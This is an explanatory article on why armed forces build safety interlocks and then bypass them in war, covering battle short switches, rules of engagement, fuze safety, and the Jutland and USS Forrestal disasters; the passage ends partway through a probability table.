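# Wartime overrides of safety interlocks, from battle short switches to relaxed rules of engagement

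## Why armed forces build protections and then bypass them

Armed forces fit their weapons with safety devices and write rules about when troops may fire. In war they deliberately bypass some of these protections, because they can lose a battle if a gun shuts down or an approval comes too late. Well-known cases range from battlecruisers in 1916 to artificial intelligence (AI) software in 2026.

Armed forces build protections to preserve their ability to fight as well as to keep people safe. The US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), an edition since replaced, commits the department to protecting people from accidental death and injury, and weapons from accidental damage, "while executing its mission of national defense". These aims usually agree, since a ship lost to fire in harbour cannot fight. In combat they can conflict, because a device that saves a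 motor from burning out may do so by stopping the gun that the motor turns.

### Devices and rules that hold back an action

An interlock is a device or rule that stops an action, or shuts a machine down, unless set conditions hold. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Microwave Ovens*, a microwave oven has two independent interlock systems that cut off the microwaves the moment someone releases the latch or opens the door. The federal regulation behind this, eCFR's *Microwave ovens*, includes rules to keep people from bypassing the interlocks. At least one must be beyond the reach of fingers or a 10-centimetre rod, and the manual must tell users not to "defeat or tamper with the safety interlocks". If a required interlock fails, a monitor must disable the oven until someone repairs it.

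A naval gun works on the same principle with more conditions. Its firing circuit carries a voltage to the primer, which ignites the propelling charge. According to *Firing Equipment (General)*, a US Navy training text, the voltage gets through only if the gun points in a safe direction, the loading gear is clear of the recoil, and the breechblock (the plug that seals the rear of the barrel) is fully closed. A part called the firing cutout prevents firing in unsafe directions. As the gun turns, it rotates a cam, a shaped disc with a small follower riding on it. The cam's raised areas correspond to positions in which the shell would hit the gun's own ship. When the follower climbs onto one, the circuit opens and the gun cannot fire, though it can keep turning.

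Navies have needed mechanisms that stop a ship's guns from firing into the ship itself. The Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, on Gene Slover's US Navy Pages, attributes "numerous casualties" to ships that fired into their own superstructure because crews had cut the mechanism's cams wrongly, misaligned them or let the mechanism decay. Unsafe firing is still a problem. The Naval Safety Command's *Afloat Negligent Discharges* (2021) reports at least nine cases in three years in which crews fired a ship's weapon by accident or in an unsafe direction. The count is a minimum because it comes from reviews of near-miss reports.

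Rules of engagement restrict the use of weapons through orders, as the cam does mechanically. They set out when, against whom and with whose approval forces may use weapons. A textbook chapter from Cambridge, *Rules of Engagement*, gives as an early example the order that an American commander supposedly gave at Bunker Hill in 1775, "Don't shoot until you see the whites of their eyes", but adds that it is too clear and too brief to qualify. The chapter *Rules of Engagement* (2020) in the US military lawyers' *Operational Law Handbook* describes two main conditions under which modern American rules allow troops to fire. The first is hostile conduct, which means that the other side commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent by threatening the imminent use of force. The second is hostile status. Once a senior authority has declared a force hostile, troops may fire on its members without waiting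 for them to do anything, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness.

Both the cam and the order block a shot until a condition is met. The cam's shape determines in advance when the gun can fire, but a soldier has to judge hostile intent on the spot, and nothing physical prevents the soldier from judging wrongly.

Interlocks can also trip falsely, shutting a system down or refusing to let it operate when no real danger exists. In the naval gun, a misaligned switch or a sticking latch can cause a false trip. *Gun Operation and Misfire Procedures*, another training text, lists such faults among the causes of a misfire, even with the round chambered and the breech closed. Engineers cannot simply design false trips away, because reducing them makes missed emergencies more likely. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, calculates this trade-off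 for industrial plants. Suppose each of two sensors trips falsely once in ten years. If either sensor alone can shut the plant down, false trips come twice as often, once in five years, but the plant is less likely to miss a real emergency. If both sensors must agree, false trips become rare, but one dead sensor leaves the plant unprotected. Ye notes that frequent false trips not only reduce production but also lead operators to stop trusting the protection and bypass it, sometimes for good.

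### Four kinds of bypass

An override is any deliberate bypass of a protection during use. Overrides come in three kinds, which differ in who planned them.

Some overrides are designed in by builders or rule-writers who foresee combat. The battle short switch, for example, keeps a machine running through some of its own protective shutdowns. The US Navy's gunnery rules of October 1948, reproduced as *Safety Precautions* on Gene Slover's US Navy Pages, include combat exceptions for some protections but not others. A crew must wait 30 minutes before opening the breech on a charge that has failed to fire, because it may still go off, but the captain may drop the wait in action. If firing damages the flame seals, which keep fire from spreading down towards the ammunition, the gun must cease firing "except in action". The limit on how many powder charges may lie exposed at each stage between magazine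 and gun has no combat exception.

An improvised bypass lacks such planning. A crew or an operator defeats the protection with whatever is at hand, usually because it keeps getting in the way. Examples include the plant operators Ye describes and anyone who jams a microwave's door latch. Nobody has tested the machine in that state, and the people in charge of it may not know about the bypass.

In an ordered relaxation, someone in authority loosens the rule itself. US rules of engagement are deliberately easier to tighten than to loosen, as the handbook chapter explains. A junior commander may add restrictions, but must report any that tighten rules the Secretary of Defense has approved. Only a combatant commander (the officer in charge of a whole theatre), the Secretary or the President can permit a weapon or tactic that the rules generally restrict. Unit self-defence is exempt, and commanders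 always keep the right to it.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a relaxation of the rules of engagement two days into the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. He told reporters that American forces had "maximum authorities" and "No stupid rules of engagement", according to the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. His opening statement did not identify a rule that had changed. At a later briefing, the department called its rules bold, precise and meant to "unleash American power, not shackle it", so rules of some kind remained.

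Some lawyers would object to calling every such change a bypass. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024), Chris De Cock, a retired colonel and law professor, argues that Western forces have carried peacetime rules into wars where they do not belong. Peacetime rules typically limit soldiers to the minimum force that a threat requires. The law of armed conflict allows more force against enemy fighters, but it still obliges an attacker to distinguish them from civilians, to take precautions and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. De Cock therefore sees dropping the minimum-force rule in a major war as correcting a mistake. His objection is fair, but it covers only relaxations that stay within the law, and a government can still have good policy reasons for keeping its rules much stricter than the law requires.

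A waiver differs from all of these in its timing. It is official permission to skip a required review, test or rule, usually granted before anyone uses the system. Civilian regulators grant waivers too. A microwave manufacturer can apply to leave certain warnings off the label, and the regulator may agree if the oven would stay within its radiation limits even under the misuse that the warning describes. The official who grants a waiver is not under fire and has time to ask for such evidence, but the decision applies to every later use of the system.

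Such early checks are currently under pressure. A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November, Hegseth issued corrected guidance to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval is not in itself a waiver, because a department can shorten the wait for a test and still require the test.

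### When carrying on is worth the risk

A simple sum helps in comparing these cases. It is a simplification made for the purpose, and it comes from no military manual. When a protection trips, the person in charge can stop or carry on. Stopping has a cost, M, whether or not the danger was real. Carrying on costs nothing if the trip was false, and causes some harm, H, if it was not. If p is the chance that the danger is real, the expected cost of carrying on is p × H. Carrying on is therefore worthwhile when

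p × H < M

Suppose a sensor cuts power to the motor that turns a ship's gun whenever it detects overheating. The figures in this example are invented and leave out loss of life. One shutdown in five responds to real overheating, and the rest are false alarms. A burnt-out motor costs $500,000. During an exercise, stopping the gun wastes $10,000 of practice time. In battle, stopping it adds one percentage point to the chance of losing a $1 billion ship, an expected loss of $10 million.

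| | Exercise | Battle |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the overheating is real | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| H, harm if it is | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| p × H | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| M, cost of stopping | $10,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Better choice | Stop | Carry on |

The motor is no safer in battle than it was in the exercise. Only M has moved, and the answer has flipped.

In the battle column, M is twenty times H, so carrying on would be right even if the crew knew the motor was burning out. The sensor's reading can't change that decision, which is the argument for a switch that ignores the sensor. In the exercise, carrying on makes sense only if fewer than one trip in fifty is real. A badly designed interlock can produce that many false trips, which is why people bypass protections in peacetime too.

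### Where the sum misleads

The person who weighs the risk often does not bear the harm, H. A commander who counts only a tenth of H will accept ten times the risk that counting all of it would justify. Under the 1948 rules the captain decides whether to skip the 30-minute wait, but the gun crew stand at the breech when it opens. The firing cutouts show the same pattern. To give each gun the widest possible field of fire, the Navy had the cams cut to protect the ship's fixed structure but not, for example, its antennas or people within range of the gun's blast. Crews could keep practice fire clear of the rigging and antennas, but in wartime, according to *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, "these hazards must be accepted". Rules of engagement can separate the decision from the harm even further, since looser rules may protect a commander's own troops while civilians suffer from the mistakes.

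People under fire also judge p badly. De Cock's article describes an incident at a British checkpoint south of Basra on 24 March 2003. An Iraqi approached throwing rocks, and the checkpoint's commander tried to talk him into stopping. Soldiers who believed the man was attacking their commander opened fire, killing the Iraqi and accidentally killing the commander. De Cock uses the case to make a legal point about self-defence, so attributing the deaths to stress is an inference, but the soldiers had seconds to weigh the threat in front of them and the danger of their own shots. A history of false trips also biases the estimate of p, because a crew that has seen twenty false alarms will tend to treat the next one as false too.

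Finally, war can raise H and p along with M. The American battleship South Dakota lost electrical power twice during a night action off Guadalcanal in November 1942, and the Bureau of Ships' *USS South Dakota BB57 Gunfire Damage* (1947) traces both failures. The shock of firing the ship's own after turret triggered the first, and the loss of power to that turret "seriously hampered" the ship. At least 26 shells then hit the ship and severed wiring throughout the superstructure. The short circuits overloaded a switchboard and cut power to fire control and internal communications for about three minutes. M was plainly very large, but the faults were real, and the ship was also burning. One shell set off ready ammunition beside an anti-aircraft mount, and another started an electrical fire that spread to life jackets.

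In the example, if battle damage means that four out of five trips respond to a real danger, and a fire that reaches ammunition would do $50 million of harm, then p × H is $40 million. That is four times the cost of stopping, so the crew should let the gun stop.

Military AI now has its own protections. These include human approval, which requires a person to agree before a weapon or targeting system acts, and usage limits, which AI companies set on what customers may do with their models. Would governments and commanders disable these protections when the stakes are highest, and would they be right about p, H and M if they did?

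## Battle short switches on ships, generators and computers

NATO's *Glossary of Terms and Definitions Concerning the Safety and Suitability for Service* (2002) defines a battle short as the capability to bypass "certain safety features in a system" so that they do not interrupt a mission. The glossary's examples are circuit overload and thermal protection. Because a battle short bypasses only some safety features, the designer has to choose which protections keep working.

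The name "battle short" is usually explained as short-circuiting a fuse before battle. A fuse contains a thin conductor that melts when too much current flows, which breaks the circuit. Before going into action, crews bridged the fuse with something that would not melt, so that a blown fuse could not stop equipment they needed. On a warship, the bridge might be a solid copper bar that fits the fuse holder in the circuit feeding a gun mount's motors. The bar provides no protection against an overload of any size, and it stays in place until someone remembers to take it out.

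### How one generator keeps running

The US Army manual *TM 9-6115-668-13* describes a more selective design on a diesel generator, down to the individual contacts. The manual for a closely related generator, *TM 9-6115-669-13&P*, explains the purpose. That generator powers a radar system, and battle short comes on during certain phases of the radar's operation, when the power supply "must be especially reliable".

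In normal running, a chain of interlocks controls the main contactor, K1, a heavy electromagnetic switch that connects the generator to its output sockets. A serious fault breaks the chain, which opens K1 and cuts power to the sockets.

The battle short switch, S21, is in the control cabinet, and a second switch is at the radar system's control station. Turning on either one energises a smaller contactor, K11, which closes some of its sets of contacts and opens the rest.

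When battle short is switched on, one contact closes and lights indicator lamp H17 to show the crew that the mode is on. Two more contacts close and send 24 volts to the starter, so the crew can crank the engine with the ordinary start switch.

The contacts that open disable the protections. One disconnects relay K2, which handles faults in oil pressure, oil or cylinder-head temperature, and battery charging. Another breaks the path through which the voltage and generator-temperature relays would trigger a shutdown. A third prevents relay K12 from operating.

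| Fault | Does the power still shut off in battle short? |
|---|---|
| Battery charging | No |
| Oil pressure | No |
| Oil or cylinder-head temperature | No |
| Air filter | No, indication only |
| Voltage too high or too low | No |
| Generator too hot | No |
| Frequency too high or too low | Yes |
| Overload | Yes |
| Reverse power (power flowing back into the generator) | Yes |

The battle short switch stops the sensors from shutting down the engine but leaves them and the fault lamps working. Unlike a copper bar in a fuse holder, it still lets the crew see faults. If oil pressure fails, the engine keeps running and the crew sees both the oil-pressure lamp and the battle short lamp.

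The manual does not explain the choice of faults. Most of the bypassed protections guard against problems that take some time to destroy the generator, such as overheating. Voltage is harder to account for, because the wrong voltage can also damage the radar that the generator powers. Presumably the designers preferred a radar running on the wrong voltage to one with no power. The generator also keeps its overload protection, although circuit overload is the NATO glossary's first example of something a battle short may bypass, so the term alone is a poor guide to what a particular switch disables.

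Signals at the radar's control station normally turn the mode on automatically, so often no soldier decides to use it. In effect, the engineers decided years earlier, when they chose which phases of radar operation justify the risk. The second manual warns crews who turn the mode on by hand to use it "only for short periods", to prevent damage to the generator.

A battle short switch also gets maintenance, unlike an improvised bypass. The U.S. Army's *TM 9-6115-645-24*, a generator manual shared with the Air Force and Marine Corps, requires technicians to disconnect the switch and check with a meter that turning it on connects four separate pairs of terminals.

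### Computers that run hot

Shipboard computers have a simpler battle short switch. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for the US Navy technicians who maintain weapon-aiming systems, describes one that bypasses a computer's over-temperature interlocks. These normally cut the power when a part has failed or the cooling is inadequate. With battle short on, the computer stays on and continues to heat up. Some models sound a horn as a warning. According to the text, a crew usually needs to run a computer this way only in battle.

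This computer helps to aim weapons, and heat can make it unreliable before it stops working. Running it hot therefore risks both ruining the machine and getting wrong answers, which a warning horn does not help anyone to spot.

Spare capacity reduces the need to take that risk. The same text describes a naval combat data system with four processors that can still do its job when one is down. A crew with such a system can let an overheating processor shut down and lose little. In the earlier sum, redundancy lowers M, the harm done by stopping, without raising the chance of a fire or a wrong answer.

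### What the design rules require

Safety engineers accepted the battle short with some reluctance. In *Software Systems Safety Design Guidelines and Recommendations*, a US Navy report, Brown (1989) wrote that a system must not permit anyone to circumvent an unsafe condition that it has detected, and made no exception for combat. NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) repeats the rule almost word for word but adds an exception for systems that require a battle short, provided that designers make sure nobody can activate it by accident or without authorisation.

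NATO also tells designers to identify in advance which conditions the battle short can safely override, and to verify by analysis that the risk is acceptable. The generator's table lists such conditions but does not include the supporting analysis. A copper bar would fail the requirement because it overrides any fault that occurs, not just those identified in advance.

The crew also has to know that the mode is on. The Department of Defense's *General Guidelines for Electronic Equipment* (2007) recommend both a visual and an audible warning. Operators should be able to see the visual warning clearly and silence the audible one by hand, after which it should reset itself. Manual silencing is sensible because crews would be tempted to improvise a way to bypass a horn they couldn't turn off during a battle.

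Some protections should stay out of the switch's reach. The Department of Defense handbook recommends that a battle short never bypass interlocks against catastrophic faults, but leaves designers to work out which faults those are. It is more exact about dangers to the people who open the equipment:

- If opening a door exposes more than 500 volts, the door needs an interlock that nobody can bypass.
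- The same applies to shields that hold back harmful microwave or radio-frequency radiation, and to those whose removal would let out X-rays above 2 milliroentgens an hour.
- At lower voltages, a technician may bypass a door interlock in order to work on live equipment, but closing the door must cancel the bypass automatically.

Under the handbook's door rules, which are mainly about maintenance, a technician may accept some risk to get a job done, but nobody may switch off the protection against a probably lethal shock. The handbook is only guidance, however, and under its own terms contractors need not comply even if a contract cites it as a requirement.

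The distinction would matter most in a nuclear reactor. According to unconfirmed stories, nuclear-powered warships have a battle short that overrides automatic reactor shutdowns. The stories may be true, but navies publish little about how they protect their reactors, and the handbook covers electronic equipment. The public rules for battle shorts therefore don't show whether such a switch exists or what it would bypass.

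Someone also has to turn the protection back on after an override. Brown's guidelines require software to verify, after a test, that technicians have restored every interlock they disabled, and to block normal operation until they have. While interlocks are disabled, the operator's console must display their status. NATO's guidance similarly forbids designs that let an interlock stay overridden after testing, training or maintenance, and it forbids computer control of overrides for those purposes. The rule against computer control does not cover combat overrides, so the radar generator's automatic battle short does not break it.

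A battle short left on after the battle is dangerous for the same reason as an interlock left off after a test. The equipment keeps running without protection when shutting it down would do little harm.

### The case for the switch

People who design battle shorts argue that the switches don't sacrifice safety, because losing power can kill the crew that the protection was meant to serve. In the earlier example of the gun motor, letting the sensor stop the gun would protect the motor but could lose the ship. The Department of Defense handbook accordingly limits the battle short to mission-critical equipment, which it defines as equipment whose shutdown would make the mission fail. Some designers of fire sprinklers likewise reason that a burnt-out pump costs less than a burnt-out building, so they bypass the protection on the pumps during an alarm.

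This argument is good when the damage stays inside the machine and comes on slowly, but it weakens if either condition fails. An engine with no oil pressure will eventually seize and cut power to the radar anyway, so the switch only delays the outage. A short circuit in damaged wiring is worse, because the heat can start a fire well away from the equipment the crew wanted to keep running. That may be why the Army's designers left the generator's overload protection in place.

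### Fuzes, which have to hold in combat

Weapon designers treat the protection built into fuzes quite differently. A fuze sets off a munition, and part of it is meant to prevent the munition from going off too early. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) describes the methods that Navy engineers at China Lake, California, had developed over about 30 years.

A basic safety and arming device uses a mechanical barrier to separate a small, sensitive detonator from the main explosive and stop the shock wave if the detonator goes off by accident. After launch, the device senses that a set of conditions has been met and waits until the weapon is a safe distance from the launcher. Only then does it line up the explosive parts so that the detonator can set off the warhead. Some newer designs have no barrier and use only insensitive explosives, which need a special high-voltage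 pulse to fire. For these designs, Navy guidelines require at least two interrupters in the energy supply, each controlled by an independent safety feature.

The safety system may fail no more than once in a million opportunities before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence. An accidentally armed fuze counts as a failure even if nothing explodes. The weapon must also work when it reaches the target, but the highest reliability figure that Fowler gives is 99.5 per cent, which allows one dud in 200, or 5,000 times the rate allowed for accidental arming.

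The limit also applies in combat. Fowler wanted designers to consider everything that could happen to a weapon between factory and target, "up to, and including, accidents and combat". If they could not prove that a more convenient design was safe, he wanted them to choose the safest practical one.

The trade-off for a fuze differs from that for a generator, because a dud wastes one weapon, while a warhead that explodes on its launcher can kill the crew and destroy the ship. A crew also needs no switch to bypass the fuze's safety conditions, because a proper launch meets them. A generator's thermal protection, however, can trip because the crew is working the machine hard, which is most likely in a fight.

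Fuze safety has still come under pressure during design. Fowler complained that conservative methods had become difficult to follow in the weapons programmes of the 1990s, when funding for this work was shrinking. But in September 2026, a US working group on fuze engineering still listed MIL-STD-1316, the basic standard behind the one-in-a-million limit, as its document for fuze safety design (FESWG, 2026).

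### Planned overrides in the Apollo programme

NASA used battle shorts during its flights to the Moon. According to later accounts of the Apollo programme, the flight director called "battle short" before each critical phase, and Mission Control staff locked the circuit breakers and bolted the doors so that nobody could enter or leave.

The military-type computers at the Honeysuckle Creek tracking station in Australia had a battle short switch that bypassed their protection against high and low voltage, high temperature and failed cooling fans. Operators used it for very short periods during critical events, such as Apollo 8's entry into lunar orbit in December 1968.

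Conditions for an override were about as favourable as they could be. Controllers knew from the flight plan when the critical minutes would come, so they could prepare the equipment in advance, and everyone in the room knew from the flight director's call that the normal protections were off. Once the manoeuvre was over, a shutdown was tolerable again and the override was no longer needed. A ship's captain, by contrast, rarely knows when a battle will start or how long it will last.

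Even here, people were at risk as well as machines. Locked breakers could have let an electrical fault become a fire, and the people in the room were behind bolted doors.

### The USS South Dakota

The crew of the battleship South Dakota, which lost power twice off Guadalcanal on the night of 14–15 November 1942, may have done the same thing in a less orderly way. A circuit breaker does the job of a fuse, but it springs open instead of melting, so it can be closed again. Some accounts report that the crew had locked one of the ship's breakers shut, and that this contributed to the loss of power under fire.

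The effects of the power loss are much better established than its cause. At about half past eleven South Dakota's radar failed, and the crew could no longer follow the Japanese ships in the dark. The ship then had to steer around burning American destroyers, whose flames lit it from behind. More electrical failures followed, and when the search radar came back it showed Japanese warships directly ahead. The ship had unintentionally come within about 5,000 yards (4.6 kilometres) of the main Japanese force. Shellfire killed about 40 of the crew and wounded about 180. The power failures were not the only reason for these losses, since the burning destroyers would have exposed the ship in any case, but they illustrate the designers' point that a blackout in battle can be deadly.

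A locked breaker could plausibly have made the blackout worse. In a well-designed electrical system, the breaker nearest a fault opens first and cuts off only the damaged circuit. If someone has locked that breaker shut, the fault keeps drawing current until a breaker further up the line opens. That breaker may supply a whole section of the ship, so locking a breaker to keep one piece of equipment powered can black out many others.

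Accounts of what happened disagree. In 1947, the Bureau of Ships blamed gun shock for the first failure and shell hits for the second. In versions based on later histories, an error in the switchboard room came first, at about 23:30, and the shock of the ship's own guns later caused a failure that disabled the search and gunnery radars for about five minutes shortly before midnight. The switchboard room error could have involved a locked breaker, but it could equally mean that somebody threw the wrong switch.

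The bureau's report deserves the most weight because it is the Navy's own technical study of the damage, though it appeared more than four years after the battle. Its findings do not rule out a locked breaker, since gun shock could have started a fault that the breaker then allowed to spread. But the causes the report identifies are enough to explain both failures without a locked breaker, and the story of the breaker is second-hand, so it is best treated as possible but unproven.

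If the story is true, it is stronger evidence against improvised bypasses than against battle short switches. A designer who follows NATO's guidance has to work out beforehand what happens when a protection is disabled, including what else will lose power, while a sailor who locks a breaker shut during a war has probably not had the chance to do this.

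## Ammunition handling at Jutland in 1916 and on USS Forrestal in 1967

At the Battle of Jutland on 31 May 1916, three British battlecruisers blew up within about two and a half hours, killing 3,309 men. On 29 July 1967, a rocket went off by accident on the flight deck of the American aircraft carrier Forrestal, and the fire that followed killed 134. Before each disaster, crews had removed barriers around their explosives to fire guns or launch aircraft faster.

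### How fire could reach a magazine

Battlecruisers had guns as large as a battleship's but gave up some armour for speed. Each shot from the 13.5-inch guns of the newer British ships used almost 300 pounds (135 kilograms) of cordite, a propellant made mainly of guncotton and nitroglycerine. The cordite came in silk bags, with patches of gunpowder to light it.

The magazines were deep in the hull. Each opened onto a handing room at the foot of a turret, where men loaded bags of cordite into a hoist. The hoist carried them up an armoured trunk to a working chamber just below the guns, and a second hoist took them on to the breech.

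A shell that burst inside the turret could ignite any charge lying there and send burning gas, or flash, down the trunk before anyone could shut a door. There were several barriers to the flash, the last being the magazine door. The hoist was in two parts, so the flash had no straight path to the bottom. Charges were supposed to stay in metal cases until the guns needed them, and only a few were supposed to be outside the magazine at once.

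Crews in many of the British battlecruisers had bypassed all of these safeguards except the break in the hoist. They left the magazine doors open during action, took charges out of their cases in advance and stacked them in the handing room and working chamber. A turret fire could then ignite one stack after another, sending flash further down each time, until the flash passed through an open door into a magazine holding tons of cordite.

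Crews did this to fire faster, because a ship that hits first may knock out the guns that would have hit it. Getting cordite to the guns was often the slow part of a drill, and stacks of ready charges removed the wait. The battlecruisers had few chances for target practice at their Rosyth base, which made volume of fire more attractive as a substitute for accuracy. Many officers also believed that cordite would burn fiercely if it caught fire but would not explode. The habit of leaving the doors open developed in the turrets, and officers who wanted faster fire tolerated it, though no admiral seems to have ordered it.

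### What each navy learned at Dogger Bank

The British and German navies had fought at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea in January 1915. A British shell pierced the armour around one of the rear turrets of the German battlecruiser Seydlitz and ignited charges in the working chamber. The flash went down to the handling room. Men trying to escape opened a door to the neighbouring turret, and the fire spread through it. The fire burned out both turrets and killed about 160 men, but the crew flooded the magazines and the ship survived.

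The German navy then cut the number of charges that crews could have outside the magazine and told them to keep the rest in their containers until the last moment. It also improved the flash-proof covers and doors along the route, although historians differ about how much of this work was complete by Jutland. British shells burned out turrets on Seydlitz and Derfflinger in that battle and killed many men, but no German battlecruiser blew up.

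The Battle of Dogger Bank gave the German navy a reason to tighten its ammunition-handling rules. Britain had won and had no burnt-out turret to examine. Most of the German squadron had escaped, however, and many British officers concluded that their ships had fired too slowly, which gave the Royal Navy a reason to loosen its own rules.

### What destroyed the British ships

Vice Admiral Sir David Beatty, who commanded the British battlecruisers, lost Indefatigable at about 16:03 and Queen Mary some twenty minutes later. He remarked, "There seems to be something wrong with our bloody ships today!" and later added that something was wrong with "our system" too. In *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?*, Lambert (1998) points out that the three lost ships, Indefatigable, Queen Mary and Invincible, had taken few hits, and that sudden internal explosions destroyed them in seconds. By one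 tally, Indefatigable had taken five heavy shells and Queen Mary seven, while Tiger took fourteen in the same phase of the battle and stayed afloat.

According to the summary in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, Lambert concluded that the ships blew up at Jutland because crews had stacked cordite bags inside the turrets to fire faster.

The older explanation is thin armour. Lambert acknowledges that nearly all authorities agree British battlecruisers had too little of it. Invincible had 7 inches on its turrets and at most 2.5 inches on its decks. This explanation was also easier for the fleet to accept, because it blamed the designers rather than the dead crews and the officers who had urged them to shoot faster.

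A third explanation is chemical. German propellant tended to burn when ignited, while British cordite could explode in a confined space. The fire on Seydlitz in 1915 consumed several tonnes of propellant without blowing up the ship. British cordite could also become unstable with age, and the battleship Vanguard blew up at anchor in 1917 with no enemy near.

These explanations are more compatible than the debate over them suggests. For a ship to blow up, a shell had to get through the armour, the flash had to reach the magazine, and the cordite there had to explode. Beatty's flagship, HMS Lion, provides a test of whether better handling could have prevented an explosion in a ship with British armour and cordite.

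Alexander Grant had joined Lion as chief gunner in 1915 and found the usual loose practices. He had the crew keep charges in their cases, open only one door to each magazine in use, and bring out no more cordite than the guns were about to fire. He reportedly satisfied himself that these precautions would not slow the guns' firing. If he was right, the other ships were taking an enormous risk to fire barely any faster.

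At Jutland a German shell burst in Lion's Q turret and killed or wounded everyone in the gunhouse. By the usual account Major Francis Harvey of the Royal Marines, dying of his wounds, ordered the men below to close the magazine doors and flood the magazine. About half an hour later a smouldering fire reached the charges still in the hoist and working chamber. The flash killed most of the men left in the lower part of the turret and buckled the magazine's walls, but by then there was water in the magazine. Harvey received a posthumous Victoria Cross.

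Lion's armour and cordite were much like Queen Mary's, so its survival is good evidence that handling mattered. But Lion is only one ship, and it was lucky that a half-hour delay gave the crew time to flood the magazine. No rule about doors could have guaranteed that. Tiger's survival also shows how much depended on where the shells landed.

The wrecks provide a little more evidence. Invincible broke in two, and both ends stood above the water for a time, which fits an explosion in the magazines amidships. Divers have reported cordite outside its proper stowage in one of Queen Mary's after turrets. If they identified it correctly, the crew of at least one lost ship was stacking charges. But that turret didn't blow up, so the find cannot show that stacked charges carried the flash that sank the ship.

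On balance, Lambert's argument is persuasive about the cause that the crews controlled. Better armour or a safer propellant would have taken years, while Grant's rules needed only an order and enforcement. After the battle, the Royal Navy tightened its handling rules and fitted flash-tight openings for passing charges out of the magazines. Jutland shows why a navy might refuse any combat exception to its limit on exposed charges, as the US Navy did in its 1948 rules.

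### Two protections on a Zuni rocket

Forrestal arrived off North Vietnam on 25 July 1967, and its aircraft flew more than 150 sorties in four days. Its F-4 Phantom fighters carried Zunis, unguided 5-inch rockets mounted under the wings in pods of four.

Navy engineers considered it impossible to fire a Zuni rocket by accident on deck, because six interlocks had to close first. *Was it the Radar?* (In Compliance Magazine) describes all six. The pilot had to select the rockets, turn on a master arming switch and press the trigger. Another switch blocked firing while the landing gear doors were open.

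The last two were on the launcher. A safety pin with a red flag held open a switch in the firing circuit. A short cable called the pigtail connected the launcher to the aircraft, and without it no power or firing signal could reach the rockets. The approved procedure was to plug in the pigtail and pull the pin only at the catapult, just before launch. A rocket that went off there would probably fly out to sea.

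Four of the six interlocks only controlled the pilot's firing signal, so they could not stop a surge that jumped from the launcher's power wire to its firing wire. The other two, the pin and the unplugged cable, were the rocket's only protections against that fault.

### Who relaxed them

According to In Compliance Magazine, plugging in at the catapult could add minutes to each launch, and pilots and squadron commanders complained that it delayed landings as well. Hurried crews also bent the connector's pins, which could cause a short circuit the next time someone used it. There was therefore a plausible safety argument for plugging in earlier, as well as an operational one.

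While Forrestal was on its way to Vietnam, weapons handlers from other carriers told its crew that they worked around the rule by connecting the pigtails while the aircraft were still parked, and that earlier captains had approved this by waiver. The rule may have left some room for interpretation. The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* reports that the instruction was to connect "just before takeoff", which most people took to mean on the catapult.

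The Navy investigation found that Forrestal's weapons boards had met about four weeks before the fire to discuss the delays. They agreed to let crews plug in early, "leaving only safety pin removal at the cat" (catapult). A memorandum of 8 July recorded the decision and went to the ship's operations officer. It never reached Captain John Beling, who had to approve any such change. Beling later testified that he knew nothing of the decision and would have refused to approve it.

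Nobody on the boards agreed to let crews pull the pin early, and their decision relied on it staying in. But when a large strike was getting ready, crews often pulled pins before the aircraft reached the catapult, again to save time. The pins also fitted loosely. Witnesses said that the wind over the deck, typically 33 to 39 miles per hour during launches, had blown some out, and in the days before the fire sailors found several while sweeping the deck for debris. Despite this warning that the one remaining protection was failing, nobody restored the other.

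### The surge

Lieutenant Commander Jim Bangert was in the cockpit of a Phantom at the starboard rear corner of the deck, its nose pointing partly across the ship. He was his squadron's armament safety officer, and he disliked the early connection. According to the second part of the In Compliance Magazine article, his crew assured him that the new procedure was approved, and he took comfort from the pin, not knowing that it was no longer in place.

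At 10:51 Bangert switched the aircraft from an external power cart to its own generators. This sent a surge through its wiring and down the pigtail, and a Zuni rocket fired. Bangert's hands were on the power switches and throttles, and the master arming switch was off.

Accounts differ on how the pin came out. According to the magazine article, a weapons loader removed it at 10:45, when he connected the pigtail. In other accounts of the inquiry's findings, it probably blew out. The crew pushed Bangert's aircraft overboard during the fire, so investigators could not examine the launcher, but they reproduced the surge in other Phantoms.

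Some engineering textbooks later blamed the ship's radar for setting off the rocket. The investigators had considered the radar and found that its main beams were pointing away from the aircraft. Bangert felt the rocket fire at the moment he switched power.

The pin might not have prevented the launch even if it had stayed in. James Russell, a retired admiral whom the Navy asked to review the findings, reported that the switch under the pin was badly designed. In bench tests it often short-circuited whether the pin was in or out. Salt air corroded the pins, and a slightly loose fit could leave the rocket effectively armed. The weapons boards had given up the simple protection of an unplugged cable and kept one that was unreliable. They had no obvious way to know this, because the Navy's engineers had told everyone that an accidental launch was impossible.

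### Why each relaxation looked safe

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how two modest changes could combine so badly. Suppose the pin fails to block a surge once in 1,000 times, crews following the plug rule make a mistake once in 1,000 times, and the two failures are independent. Suppose also that every surge is strong enough to fire an unprotected rocket.

| Safety pin | Pigtail | Chance that a surge fires the rocket |
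|---|---|---|
| Left in until the catapult | Plugged in at the catapult | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Left in until the catapult | Plugged in early | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pulled early | Plugged in at the catapult | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pulled early | Plugged in early | Certain |

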